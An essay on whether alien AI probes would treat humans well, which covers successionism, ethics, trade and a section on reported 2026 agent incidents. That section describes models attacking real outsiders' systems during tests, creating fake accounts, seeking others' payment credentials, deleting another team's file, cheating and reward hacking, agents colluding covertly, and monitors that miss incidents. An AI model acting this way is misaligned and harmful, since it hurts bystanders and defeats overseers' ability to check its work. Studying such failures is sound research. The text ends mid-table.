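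Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines and people to prefer different places. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he observed that the sunlit vacuum of space suits mechanics and electronics but kills living things. He predicted that machines would find cheap energy and plenty of unremarkable asteroids there, while Earth would be crowded and heavily taxed.

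This is a good reason to expect machines to keep their distance, but it gives no protection if they come closer. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) attributes the risk from superintelligence, whether artificial, posthuman or alien, to indifference. Different needs can even make an indifferent neighbour more dangerous. Two countries fighting over farmland both want it to remain farmland, but a machine that doesn't breathe has no reason to preserve the oxygen humans need.

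The British scientist James Lovelock considered himself an optimist, yet he thought machines might replace green plants with photovoltaic ones and grow trees that bear batteries instead of fruit, according to *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019). Oxygen levels would plummet, and the sky would turn from blue to brown.

### Lovelock's cyborgs

Lovelock was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis, which holds that living things and their surroundings interact to keep Earth habitable. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that self-sufficient machines would soon design and build themselves. He called them cyborgs, though they need not have any living parts.

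James Lovelock did not expect a war between humans and the intelligent machines he called cyborgs. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from his book *Novacene*, he argues that "Gaia will keep the peace" because the cyborgs will need humans and the rest of the living world to keep the planet cool as the Sun grows hotter. By his account, neither cyborgs nor humans can tolerate more than about 50 °C.

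The best objections come from Lovelock himself. He says that the cyborgs will need us "initially at least", and he suggests that they might cool Earth with mirrors. The Sun brightens by about 1% every hundred million years, and a sunshade only roughly the size of Mongolia, placed 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun, would cancel that. Any machine able to build one could do without forests. Lovelock thought that organic life would probably die out eventually and that the cyborgs would grieve no more than we do for our ancestor species.

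Lovelock's argument also assumes that the machines have to live on Earth. In Science Focus's *James Lovelock*, he said they might one day move somewhere more comfortable, though he couldn't think of anywhere better in the Solar System. If Moravec was right about the vacuum, they could leave almost at once. A probe that had spent 10,000 years between the stars would not depend on Earth's climate. Lovelock wasn't considering alien visitors, since he believed there were no aliens.

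The remaining hope is that machines would value us without needing us. Lovelock expected them to see humans much as we see plants, and thought they might exhibit living humans the way Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whom Powell interviewed, thought nobody could know, because such predictions depend on untested answers to questions about brains and consciousness.

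### Moravec's descendants

Moravec hoped that the machines would be our children. Wright (2026) recalls in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* that in 1987 Moravec looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride" when they call themselves our descendants. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, Platt quotes him as saying that robots would learn everything from us and that their goals "will be imitations of ours".

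He relied on built-in laws rather than affection to secure this. In his 1994 essay, robots run all the companies on Earth, while humans keep the vote and live on the companies' taxes. Each company's software contains a body of law, a more elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which determines the outcomes it prefers, so the company has no motive to cheat. If one goes wrong anyway, police clauses require the others to withhold their services or use force against it.

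In the interview, preserved in Elon University's database of predictions, Moravec said the trouble starts when a company fails and leaves a research division running in space. The division's laws rarely apply to the situations it meets, and it rewrites itself with no voters to direct it. Moravec called such machines "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He expected them to treat one another fairly decently, because they would live for a very long time and remember who had cheated. They would seldom fight, since a third party could eat the remains. But he also thought that any that failed to keep up with their neighbours would likely be eaten, and that this might routinely happen to people who stayed too long on slow Earth before turning themselves into machines.

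When Platt objected that the scheme seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said everything would depend on how people created it. He has since lost much of his reason for confidence. In an interview at 77, described in Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), he says he had expected engineers to code a machine's abilities one module at a time. Neural networks instead develop their abilities from data, which leaves people even less able to constrain them. He still regards our replacement as a natural succession of generations, but concedes it could end in an Oedipal conflict.

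Moravec is more optimistic about our successors than about us. A similar view is now called "AI successionism". Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of it as the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that we should hand over the world even if we go extinct. Torres objects that the label hides a larger group who would also have our species replaced, but by transformed versions of themselves. Both views give people alive today little reason to feel safe. The hope that machines would regard us as family also doesn't extend to an alien probe, since humans would not have created it.

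### Schneider's and Loeb's warnings

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in Nautilus that an alien AI could be more dangerous than biological aliens, because its goals might conflict with those of living things and it would be smarter and harder to kill. Its makers may also have lost control of it, as many people fear we will lose control of ours. She accepts that a truly advanced civilization would probably have no interest in us, but warns that one hostile civilization among millions could be catastrophic.

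How much this should worry us depends on how many civilizations can reach us. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hostile, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 1 in 100,000 for ten civilizations and 63% for a million. Borisenko would add that a million peaceful civilizations might restrain the hostile one, though they would have to notice it and get here in time.

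Schneider's more unusual worry is about consciousness. We value other animals partly because we think they have experiences, which is why most people recoil from killing a chimpanzee but not from eating an apple. A machine with experiences of its own might recognize ours. But a superintelligence might do without consciousness to be more efficient, much as people drive a familiar road without paying attention. It might then see nothing special in a creature that feels. Even a conscious machine might doubt that biological creatures can be conscious.

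Consciousness seems to matter less than she suggests. A machine that feels nothing could still protect people if its makers had given it that goal, and many people eat pigs despite believing that pigs feel pain.

The astronomer Avi Loeb doubts that morality would help us, whatever the machine feels. Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, but in Scientific American's *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, Loeb says that human history makes him doubt that all the intelligent beings in the Milky Way would commit to such a law. A Kantian could answer that the law still binds those who break it, but that would not protect their victims. Like Hester, Loeb expects what we meet to be the result of selection, which would favour any code of conduct that helps machines to last and spread.

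Selection for spreading need not favour cruelty, however. If one star in a million has inhabitants, a lineage of probes with a rule to avoid inhabited stars gives up only a millionth of its territory, which would hardly slow its spread. But because the rule makes so little difference to spreading, selection would also do almost nothing to stop errors or redesign from removing it. A lineage could follow the rule for a very long time and then abandon it without spreading any less successfully.

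Loeb suggests studying a probe before deciding how to treat it, first by working out what data it is collecting and then by seeing how it responds to our actions. Loeb argues that governments should act consistently, under a body such as the United Nations, because mixed messages would make the probe's responses impossible to interpret. We might need our own AI to understand the probe. Loeb also cites the Trojan Horse as a reminder that first impressions can mislead.

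The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what such a study could achieve. If $F$ means that the probe is friendly, $H$ that it is hostile and $E$ is what we see it do, then

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid H)}.$$

A friendly scientific probe and a hostile scout would both map our cities and listen to our broadcasts. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so we learn very little from watching a probe collect data. Its responses to us could reveal more, particularly if behaving well meant giving something up. If people asked it to leave a rich deposit on the Moon, and 80% of friendly probes would go but only 20% of hostile ones, its leaving would quadruple the odds that it is friendly. But a patient hostile probe might give up one deposit to gain our trust, so no single test would settle whether it is friendly. Loeb's choice between friend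 and foe also leaves out probes that are indifferent to us.

### Selfish and universalist visitors

Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish from universalist civilizations by what they value for its own sake. A selfish civilization values only its own lives, happiness or whatever else it cares about. A universalist one values these things equally wherever they occur, so if it values happiness, it values ours as much as its own. They show that even a universalist civilization could destroy us.

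Even a visitor that values conscious minds and counts each human as equal to one of its own kind could justify replacing us, without malice or bias. Earth intercepts about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ W of sunlight, and a human brain runs on about 20 W. If machine minds needed the same power, that sunlight could run almost $9 \times 10^{15}$ of them, about a million for every person alive.

A machine that wants as many minds as possible would do better to keep eight billion humans and build its own minds around the asteroids while there is still unused sunlight. But it would eventually run out of empty places, and then it could add more minds by replacing humans.

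A different kind of ethics would save us. A visitor that thought killing wronged the victim, whatever came afterwards, would not treat people as replaceable. Baum and colleagues' definition of universalism leaves out this view because it is based on what a civilization tries to maximize. They do consider a visitor that values civilizations themselves, and think it very unlikely to remove us to make room for others, because humanity is so well tuned to its environment. The million-to-one figure makes that reason look weak. A better reason is that a visitor that prizes variety would lose something irreplaceable if it removed us. Yet the same visitor might attack us if it thought our growth threatened other civilizations, and one that valued ecosystems might conclude, as some humans already argue, that Earth would be better off without us.

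A selfish visitor could be harmless if it needed only a little starlight. To predict what a visitor will do, we would have to know both how much it wants and whose welfare it cares about.

Baum and colleagues describe about fifteen ways in which contact could harm humanity and only about five in which it could help. They warn that this doesn't make harm likely, and they assign no probabilities. The count depends partly on how finely the possibilities are divided. Being eaten, enslaved or attacked could be listed as three harms or as one without changing the risk. Harms can also outnumber benefits and still be less likely, just as a flight can go wrong in dozens of ways but usually arrives safely.

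### Conquest, animals and conservation

Both sides lean heavily on comparisons with human behaviour. These are useful only if a probe would want what the stronger party wanted.

The geographer Jared Diamond, whom Baum and colleagues quote, fears that aliens would treat us as humans have treated unfamiliar people and apes, by killing, infecting, displacing or enslaving them. European colonizers wanted farmland, precious metals, labour and converts. A probe has no use for farmland, brings or builds its own workers, and can mine metal from uninhabited asteroids. It might want converts if its makers had a creed to spread. Disease also caused many of the deaths in the Americas, without anyone planning it. A machine with no biology should carry no germs, but a computer virus or the shock of meeting a far superior culture might still do harm.

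The colonial comparison fits better where Kent uses it, to argue that strong aggressors have seldom cared whether the weak were peaceful. That seems as relevant to machines as to empires, and it doesn't depend on the probe wanting gold.

Humans have used animals for food, body parts, work and amusement. Aliens who built a probe probably couldn't digest us, and a machine wouldn't eat us. But it can be very hard to guess what else a stronger party might want. Van Belle mentions that people have valued sperm whales for ambergris, a waxy substance from their guts. It was used in perfume, which no whale could have foreseen. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane once told Carl Sagan that people keep sea lions in captivity partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses. Humans may also have some ability that aliens or their machines would value, without knowing it.

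Habitat loss is the comparison that applies most easily to a probe. A developer who drains a marsh wants the land, and usually has no use for the frogs and no hostility toward them. A probe might well seek a site too.

Optimists' favourite comparison is with conservation. Baum and colleagues distinguish conservationists, who protect an ecosystem because people benefit from it, from preservationists, who protect it for its own sake. A probe that studied Earth would have the conservationist's reason to protect it, but only for as long as it benefited. A preservationist probe would be more dependable, but it might protect the planet from us. The British authorities in Tanganyika, for example, moved the Maasai out of the Serengeti when they made it a park for wildlife.

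Conservation also tends to save a portion and leave the rest for other uses. The Futurist (1999) reports that Moravec thought robots might reduce us to the status of pets or animals in a nature preserve. People might live well that way, but they wouldn't be partners. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, credits the bioethicist Nick Agar with the underlying point that we live under the rule of any power far beyond our understanding, even one that means us well.

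### Kind makers and their probes

Most of the optimists' arguments are about civilizations rather than the machines humanity would meet, and a wise and gentle civilization could still send a dangerous machine. Baum and colleagues' harmful scenarios include a benevolent civilization that accidentally releases an AI it can't control, or self-copying probes with a faulty design. The makers might also give the probe good intentions but know nothing about humans. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* warns that even a well-meaning superintelligence could be dangerous if it didn't understand what people value, such as their freedom. Even if the probe understood humans well at launch, its goals might drift on the way.

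Distance makes rules harder to enforce. In 1542 the Spanish crown issued the New Laws, which limited what settlers in the Americas could demand from conquered people. Settlers in Peru rebelled, and their forces killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. The king was only months away by ship. A probe's makers could be thousands of years away, or extinct. The probe might also have the same problem as Moravec's orphaned companies, because rules that never come up on an empty asteroid could lapse before it reached an inhabited planet.

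The reverse can happen too. Makers who cared about nobody but themselves might send a small survey craft that did no harm to anyone. Let $k$ be the chance that the makers are kind, $s$ the chance that a kind civilization's probe treats us well, and $u$ the same chance for an unkind one's. The overall chance of good treatment is

$$ks + (1-k)u = u + k(s-u).$$

The makers' character matters only as far as it changes what the probe does. Suppose the chance of a good outcome for us is 50% if the makers are kind ($s$), because kind makers often fail to build kind machines, and 40% if they are not ($u$), because many probes need very little. Raising the chance that the makers are kind from 10% to 90% would then raise the overall chance of a good outcome only from 41% to 49%. If makers could reliably give a probe their own values, so that $s$ was 95% and $u$ was still 40%, the same change would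 raise it from about 46% to about 90%.

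## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

Whether kind makers can build a kind machine is partly a practical question, and we can examine only human attempts. The most capable AI systems humans have built are language models. Companies train these on large amounts of human writing, then reward them for succeeding at tasks, a method called reinforcement learning. Many now work as agents, acting alone for hours or days, so they are the closest thing we have to the AI that would run a probe. In 2026, several of them attacked strangers' computers during tests of their hacking skills.

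### Harm in pursuit of a task

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. Each model had to find secret data on a target machine in a fictional scenario. Each was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The safeguards that normally block such attacks were off, as is usual in these tests.

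The models handled the mistake differently. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It kept writing in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then realized its mistake and stopped at once. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same record.

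Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This supports the pessimists' claim that a machine can do harm simply because it is pursuing some other task.

The most revealing experiments concern a separate incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. The model submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the change. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos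 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, of which this was the worst.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when left to continue, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

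Facts about the victim therefore changed the model's answers but not its actions, while an order changed its actions in most runs. Facts can sometimes change a model's actions too. In the incident that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 stopped once researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, though weaker evidence had made little difference.

This looks like a small example of Bostrom's point that a strong enough desire could override a moral belief, though it is risky to treat a model's answers as its beliefs. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Six of the seven models in the replay showed the same mismatch, often attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking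 runs included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### Money and shared storage

Mythos 5 also looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address for publishing its software. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service instead.

This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. But the money was only a means to finish a task that had an end, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a machine with an open-ended goal would keep accumulating it.

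Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a simpler test in which it gives agents ordinary office and programming jobs and watches for cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent had nothing against the other team, and a probe clearing ground for a factory could make the same kind of mistake and destroy something irreplaceable.

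### How much makers can change

Models from different companies behave very differently, which suggests that makers have a good deal of influence over how their models behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But models from a single company also vary widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Most of this cheating hurts nobody, so these figures are better evidence that makers can shape conduct than that they can instil regard for people.

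Instructions can also reduce cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with no warning and 8.5% of the time with the sternest warning, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. However, warnings made four models cheat more, and some of the remaining cheating took a different form. Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards is an unreliable check. In UK AISI's experiments, models that had tried to cheat described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

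Järviniemi and colleagues also measured how often models attack outsiders. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
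|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

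The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, while OpenAI's models attacked more with each new version. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back mainly over practical obstacles might attack once it can. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers. But in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently when the results are real.

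The improvement in the Claude models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. The newer models may behave better, or they may just be better at spotting tests. Anthropic has some evidence of real improvement, because models showed less biased reasoning on a separate test when it added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning.

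Rates of harm were much higher in Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. For Mythos 5.1, that is a hundred times the rate in the table. One likely reason is that a model could succeed in Anthropic's exercise only by doing something it wasn't permitted to do. If so, a probe that could complete its mission only by harming us would be much more dangerous than the same probe if it could get what it needed elsewhere.

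### What later training did to one model

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its makers want or to do whatever earns the reward, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The two usually look the same because the grader (the automatic process that scores the model's work) normally rewards what the makers want.

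The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, separated the two by giving copies of the same model false beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

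$$\Delta = P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards finishing}) - P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty}).$$

They did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. $\Delta$ rose from 16 percentage points (40% − 24%) in an early version to 78 points (87% − 9%) in a late one. The late version also sided with the grader more often in tests of coding style, where the choice had no moral importance.

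This run included no safety training, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others, so the figures don't describe a finished product. They still suggest a serious problem for anyone launching a probe. A machine that behaves well because a grader is watching would lose that reason at another star. Testing a probe in the Solar System first, as Freitas suggested, might not reveal the problem, because the probe would behave well throughout the test.

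### Agents working together

Present AI agents can cooperate on a large scale, even when they aren't supposed to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to learn something useful to the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

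This is encouraging for anyone who doubts that machines can cooperate, but not for the outsider they cooperated against.

Bad conduct can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating carried over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

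For self-copying probes, this would be a form of goal drift that no checksum could detect, because every probe's program might be intact. One probe would find a way round a rule, and others would learn it from the record of its actions. Local audits of the kind Ivliev proposes could help the workaround spread, since an auditor has to look at the bad behaviour to catch it. Makers could limit what probes tell one another, but the probes would then be less able to warn each other about real dangers.

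Agents in both studies mostly dealt with others that had the same kind of task. Neither study tested the situation humans and a visiting probe would face, in which two parties with different goals and very unequal power have to divide something they both want.

### From these models to a probe

All these systems learned from human writing, and people trained them. A probe from another civilization would have neither in its history. Twenty models can look like a large sample, but they share so much that they count for far fewer when the question is how machine minds in general behave. A standard formula for the effective size of a sample is

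$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $\rho$ is how strongly their common origin makes them alike, from 0 to 1. If $\rho$ is 0.9, twenty models are worth 1.1 independent ones. At 0.5 they are worth 1.9. Nobody can measure $\rho$ without a machine from somewhere else, so this is the same problem as estimating alien hostility from human wars.

Mythos 5 recognized harm when asked and attacked anyway, so it is no longer plausible that any machine clever enough to recognize harm will avoid causing it. How often alien machines would do the same depends on where the fault comes from. If models learned to make excuses from human writing, an alien machine might never have learned to. If the fault comes from rewarding a machine for finishing tasks, any makers who trained their machines that way could face the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues lean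 towards the second explanation, but their evidence is indirect, and Anthropic's search of its training data found no single cause.

The evidence bears much more directly on probes that humans might send, whose minds could well descend from these models. Barlow's rule that a probe should stop and report home if it finds complex life works only if the probe acknowledges that it has found some. Every clearly invalid justification that Järviniemi and colleagues found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the victim was simulated. If a probe had the same bias and needed to build a factory, it might conclude that life in an ocean was just unusual chemistry.

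People on Earth might not find out, either. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the situation as not real. People reading a probe's reports years later would have the same problem, and they could not inspect the planet themselves.

How often a machine causes harm also depends on how often it has the chance. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs, a rate of about one in 69 million. UK AISI's rate was nine in 43. Anthropic and UK AISI used different standards of severity, but opportunity must explain much of the difference, because in most of Anthropic's transcripts the model never encountered a real target. An unsupervised probe building a factory in an inhabited system would have opportunities to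 cause harm every day.

Testing can't make up for that. If a model does nothing wrong in $n$ runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Three hundred clean runs therefore rule out only rates above 1%. Barlow's plan requires the chance of a runaway at each copying to stay below 1 in 40 trillion. It would take about 120 trillion clean runs, none of which the model had recognized as a test, to show by testing alone that the probes' conduct was equally reliable.

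### Evidence that could change the odds

The strongest evidence for optimism would be a model that gives up its task to spare strangers when no rule tells it to, it doesn't suspect a test, and it can succeed only by harming them. Researchers could also vary how much of the task the model had to sacrifice, which would help replace Greenblatt's guess about slight motives with a measurement. If more capable models were willing to sacrifice more, the case for sending intelligent probes would be much stronger.

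The strongest evidence for the pessimistic view would be a model that keeps gathering money or computing power after its task is done, which none of the agents in these incidents clearly did. A rise in attacks with each more capable version, among models that don't suspect a test, would also support that view. OpenAI's three models are not a clear example, because GPT-6 Astra's suspicions about its surroundings make the change from the previous version hard to interpret.

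The most useful experiment for predicting how alien probes would behave would be to train capable agents on as little human writing as possible, using several different methods, and see how they treat bystanders. If all the agents were reckless, the cause would probably be something that alien makers would share. Restraint in all of them would give optimists the first evidence that it doesn't have to come from humans.

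## Trade and partnership between unequal parties

A machine that cared nothing for people might still treat them well if it gained more from trading with them than from harming them. Humans might have something to sell even to a superintelligence that was better than them at everything, though sceptics disagree. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more cheaply than the other. But he assumed that neither country would seize the resources the other needs to survive.

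### A trade in which both sides gain

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video, so it is at least 500 times better at both. But a video takes the AI as much energy as four hamburgers, while it takes the person only as much as one. Economists would say the person has a comparative advantage in videos. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, each uses half the energy they would have needed to make what they received.

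| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Person's cost for two hamburgers | 20,000 J | 10,000 J |
| AI's cost for one cat video | 20 J | 10 J |

Any price between one and four hamburgers leaves both parties better off. That would still be true if the AI became a thousand times more efficient at both jobs, but it would then save only a hundredth of a joule on each video.

Now suppose that the person's energy comes from a field that collects sunlight. With the 10,000 joules that go into one human video, the AI could make 500. If the person turns all the field's energy into videos, trade saves the AI 0.1% of what the field yields, but by taking the field it would get the whole yield. A machine that gives people no weight does better by trading only if

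$$g > r - c,$$

where $g$ is its yearly gain from trade, $r$ is what the humans' land and energy would yield each year in its hands, and $c$ is the cost of taking them, spread over the years. In the example, seizing the field would have to cost more than 99.9% of its yield. (A machine with even a slight concern for people would add that to the left-hand side, which could be enough because sparing Earth costs so little.)

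Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have gained by trading with the people who lived there, but those people's labour wasn't necessarily worth more than their land. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that all parties continue to exist.

### What human work would be worth

A machine will not pay a person more for a job than it would cost the machine to do it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. Whether people can live on that wage depends on which resource the machine is short of. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It may hire people to look after its servers if it is short of computer chips,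 because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it will do the work itself and let them starve.

Hein's computer equivalent to one human brain uses 100 megawatts, so it would need 500 megawatts of sunlight if its solar panels were 20% efficient. Growing food for a 100-watt human body at 1% efficiency takes 10 kilowatts of light. At those rates, a machine short of energy would use roughly 50,000 times as much light to replace a human thinker as to feed one. But if an equivalent computer ran on 20 watts, as the brain does, it would need only a hundredth as much light as the person. A civilization old enough to send probes probably has computers closer to the brain's efficiency.

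Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that machines able to do every job could push wages below what a human needs to survive. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo expects average wages to rise if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. That condition leaves out land, which people need for food and machines might use for something else. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models a milder case, in which AI matches the average human. Specialists' wages fall by 30% and coordinators' by 46%, but nobody loses a job. Workers in that model can turn down a bad offer, and nobody takes their homes.

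### Horses and ants

Horses are the usual warning that comparative advantage may not protect the weaker party. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. The essay points out that horses never traded with anyone. Ricardo's countries can each refuse a deal and live on what they produce, but a horse could not refuse to work and owned no pasture. If a dictator had conquered Portugal and forced its people to make wine, he would still have had reason to divide the work efficiently between Portugal and England, but he would have decided whether the Portuguese benefited.

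People might fare better than horses did when engines replaced them. *What about the horses*, a follow-up to *AGI will not make labor worthless*, gives three reasons: engines were perfect substitutes for horses but AIs aren't for humans, better tools make people more productive, and people will own the AIs. The third reason wouldn't apply to a visiting probe, because nobody on Earth would own it. The second could still hold if the probe shared its technology. In the toy model in *Learning more from horse employment history*, people can keep a living wage if the technology that helps them work improves fast enough compared with the technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 1 or 2% a year and the second by more than 10%, human labour becomes obsolete. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before, and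 no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Grace argues that ants would be well worth hiring, since they could clean pipes, chase away other insects or look for leaks inside walls. A colony of a million eats about 2 kg of food a day, so Grace guesses that it would clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for $5 a day. We can't make such trades because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay. They may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes.

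We are better placed than ants in one respect, because an AI could talk to us. Grace acknowledges that we may end up worse off in another, because ants can do many things that humans can't, while machines may eventually do everything that humans can. Even then, people could offer to get out of the way, and accepting that offer would take a machine less effort than removing them.

A visitor from another star would first have to learn a human language. Bracewell's probe was meant to do something like that, and any machine that had listened to decades of broadcasts would have a good start. Keeping promises could be harder. A person can keep a promise, but humanity has about 200 governments, and none of them can bind the others. Being useful would not guarantee either side a fair deal, since farmers have used ants to control pests since about 400 AD without the ants' agreement.

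### Ellery's bargain

Alex Ellery proposes in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that a probe should pay for the raw material it takes. It could offer scientific or cultural information, manufactured goods up to the size of an O'Neill colony, power from space, or transport such as electromagnetic launchers. The most valuable payments would be an interstellar engine and a universal constructor, the machine in Tipler's argument that can build any device, including a copy of itself. The probe would make the goods on the spot, so shipping them would cost almost nothing.

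Ellery thinks the probe will most likely find nobody to pay, in which case it leaves the payment for any intelligent species that evolves later. He suggests looking for such a gift under the Moon's surface, where metallic asteroids have left deposits of tungsten, nickel and cobalt. Only a species with a serious mining industry would dig there, so the gift would stay hidden until somebody could use it. He wants the gift to be worth more than the material the probe took, since gifts create an obligation to give something back.

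Ellery's proposal assumes that a sense of fairness evolves widely. He points to capuchin monkeys, which object to unequal rewards, and to chimpanzees, which try to even them out. But these animals share an ancestor with humans, so all three are close to a single case of fairness evolving. In the best-known capuchin experiment, the monkeys that protested were the ones getting less, whereas his bargain needs the stronger party to object to getting more. Chimpanzees come closer to that, but only with other chimpanzees, and not with weaker species such as the monkeys they hunt. A machine would have a sense of fairness only if its makers gave it one or if it learned one from dealing with equals.

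He also notes that animals often respect whoever held a territory first. That would favour humanity against a newcomer, but not against a probe that had started mining the Moon a million years before humans existed.

Another assumption is that tit-for-tat applies, a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. Ellery overstates its value when he calls it optimal in any social interaction, and elsewhere in the same paper he says that a single encounter between strangers favours destroying the other. Salib and Goldstein's scores for a sale without a contract show when repetition helps. The humans' score comes first in each pair.

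| | Visitor delivers | Visitor cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Humans deliver | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
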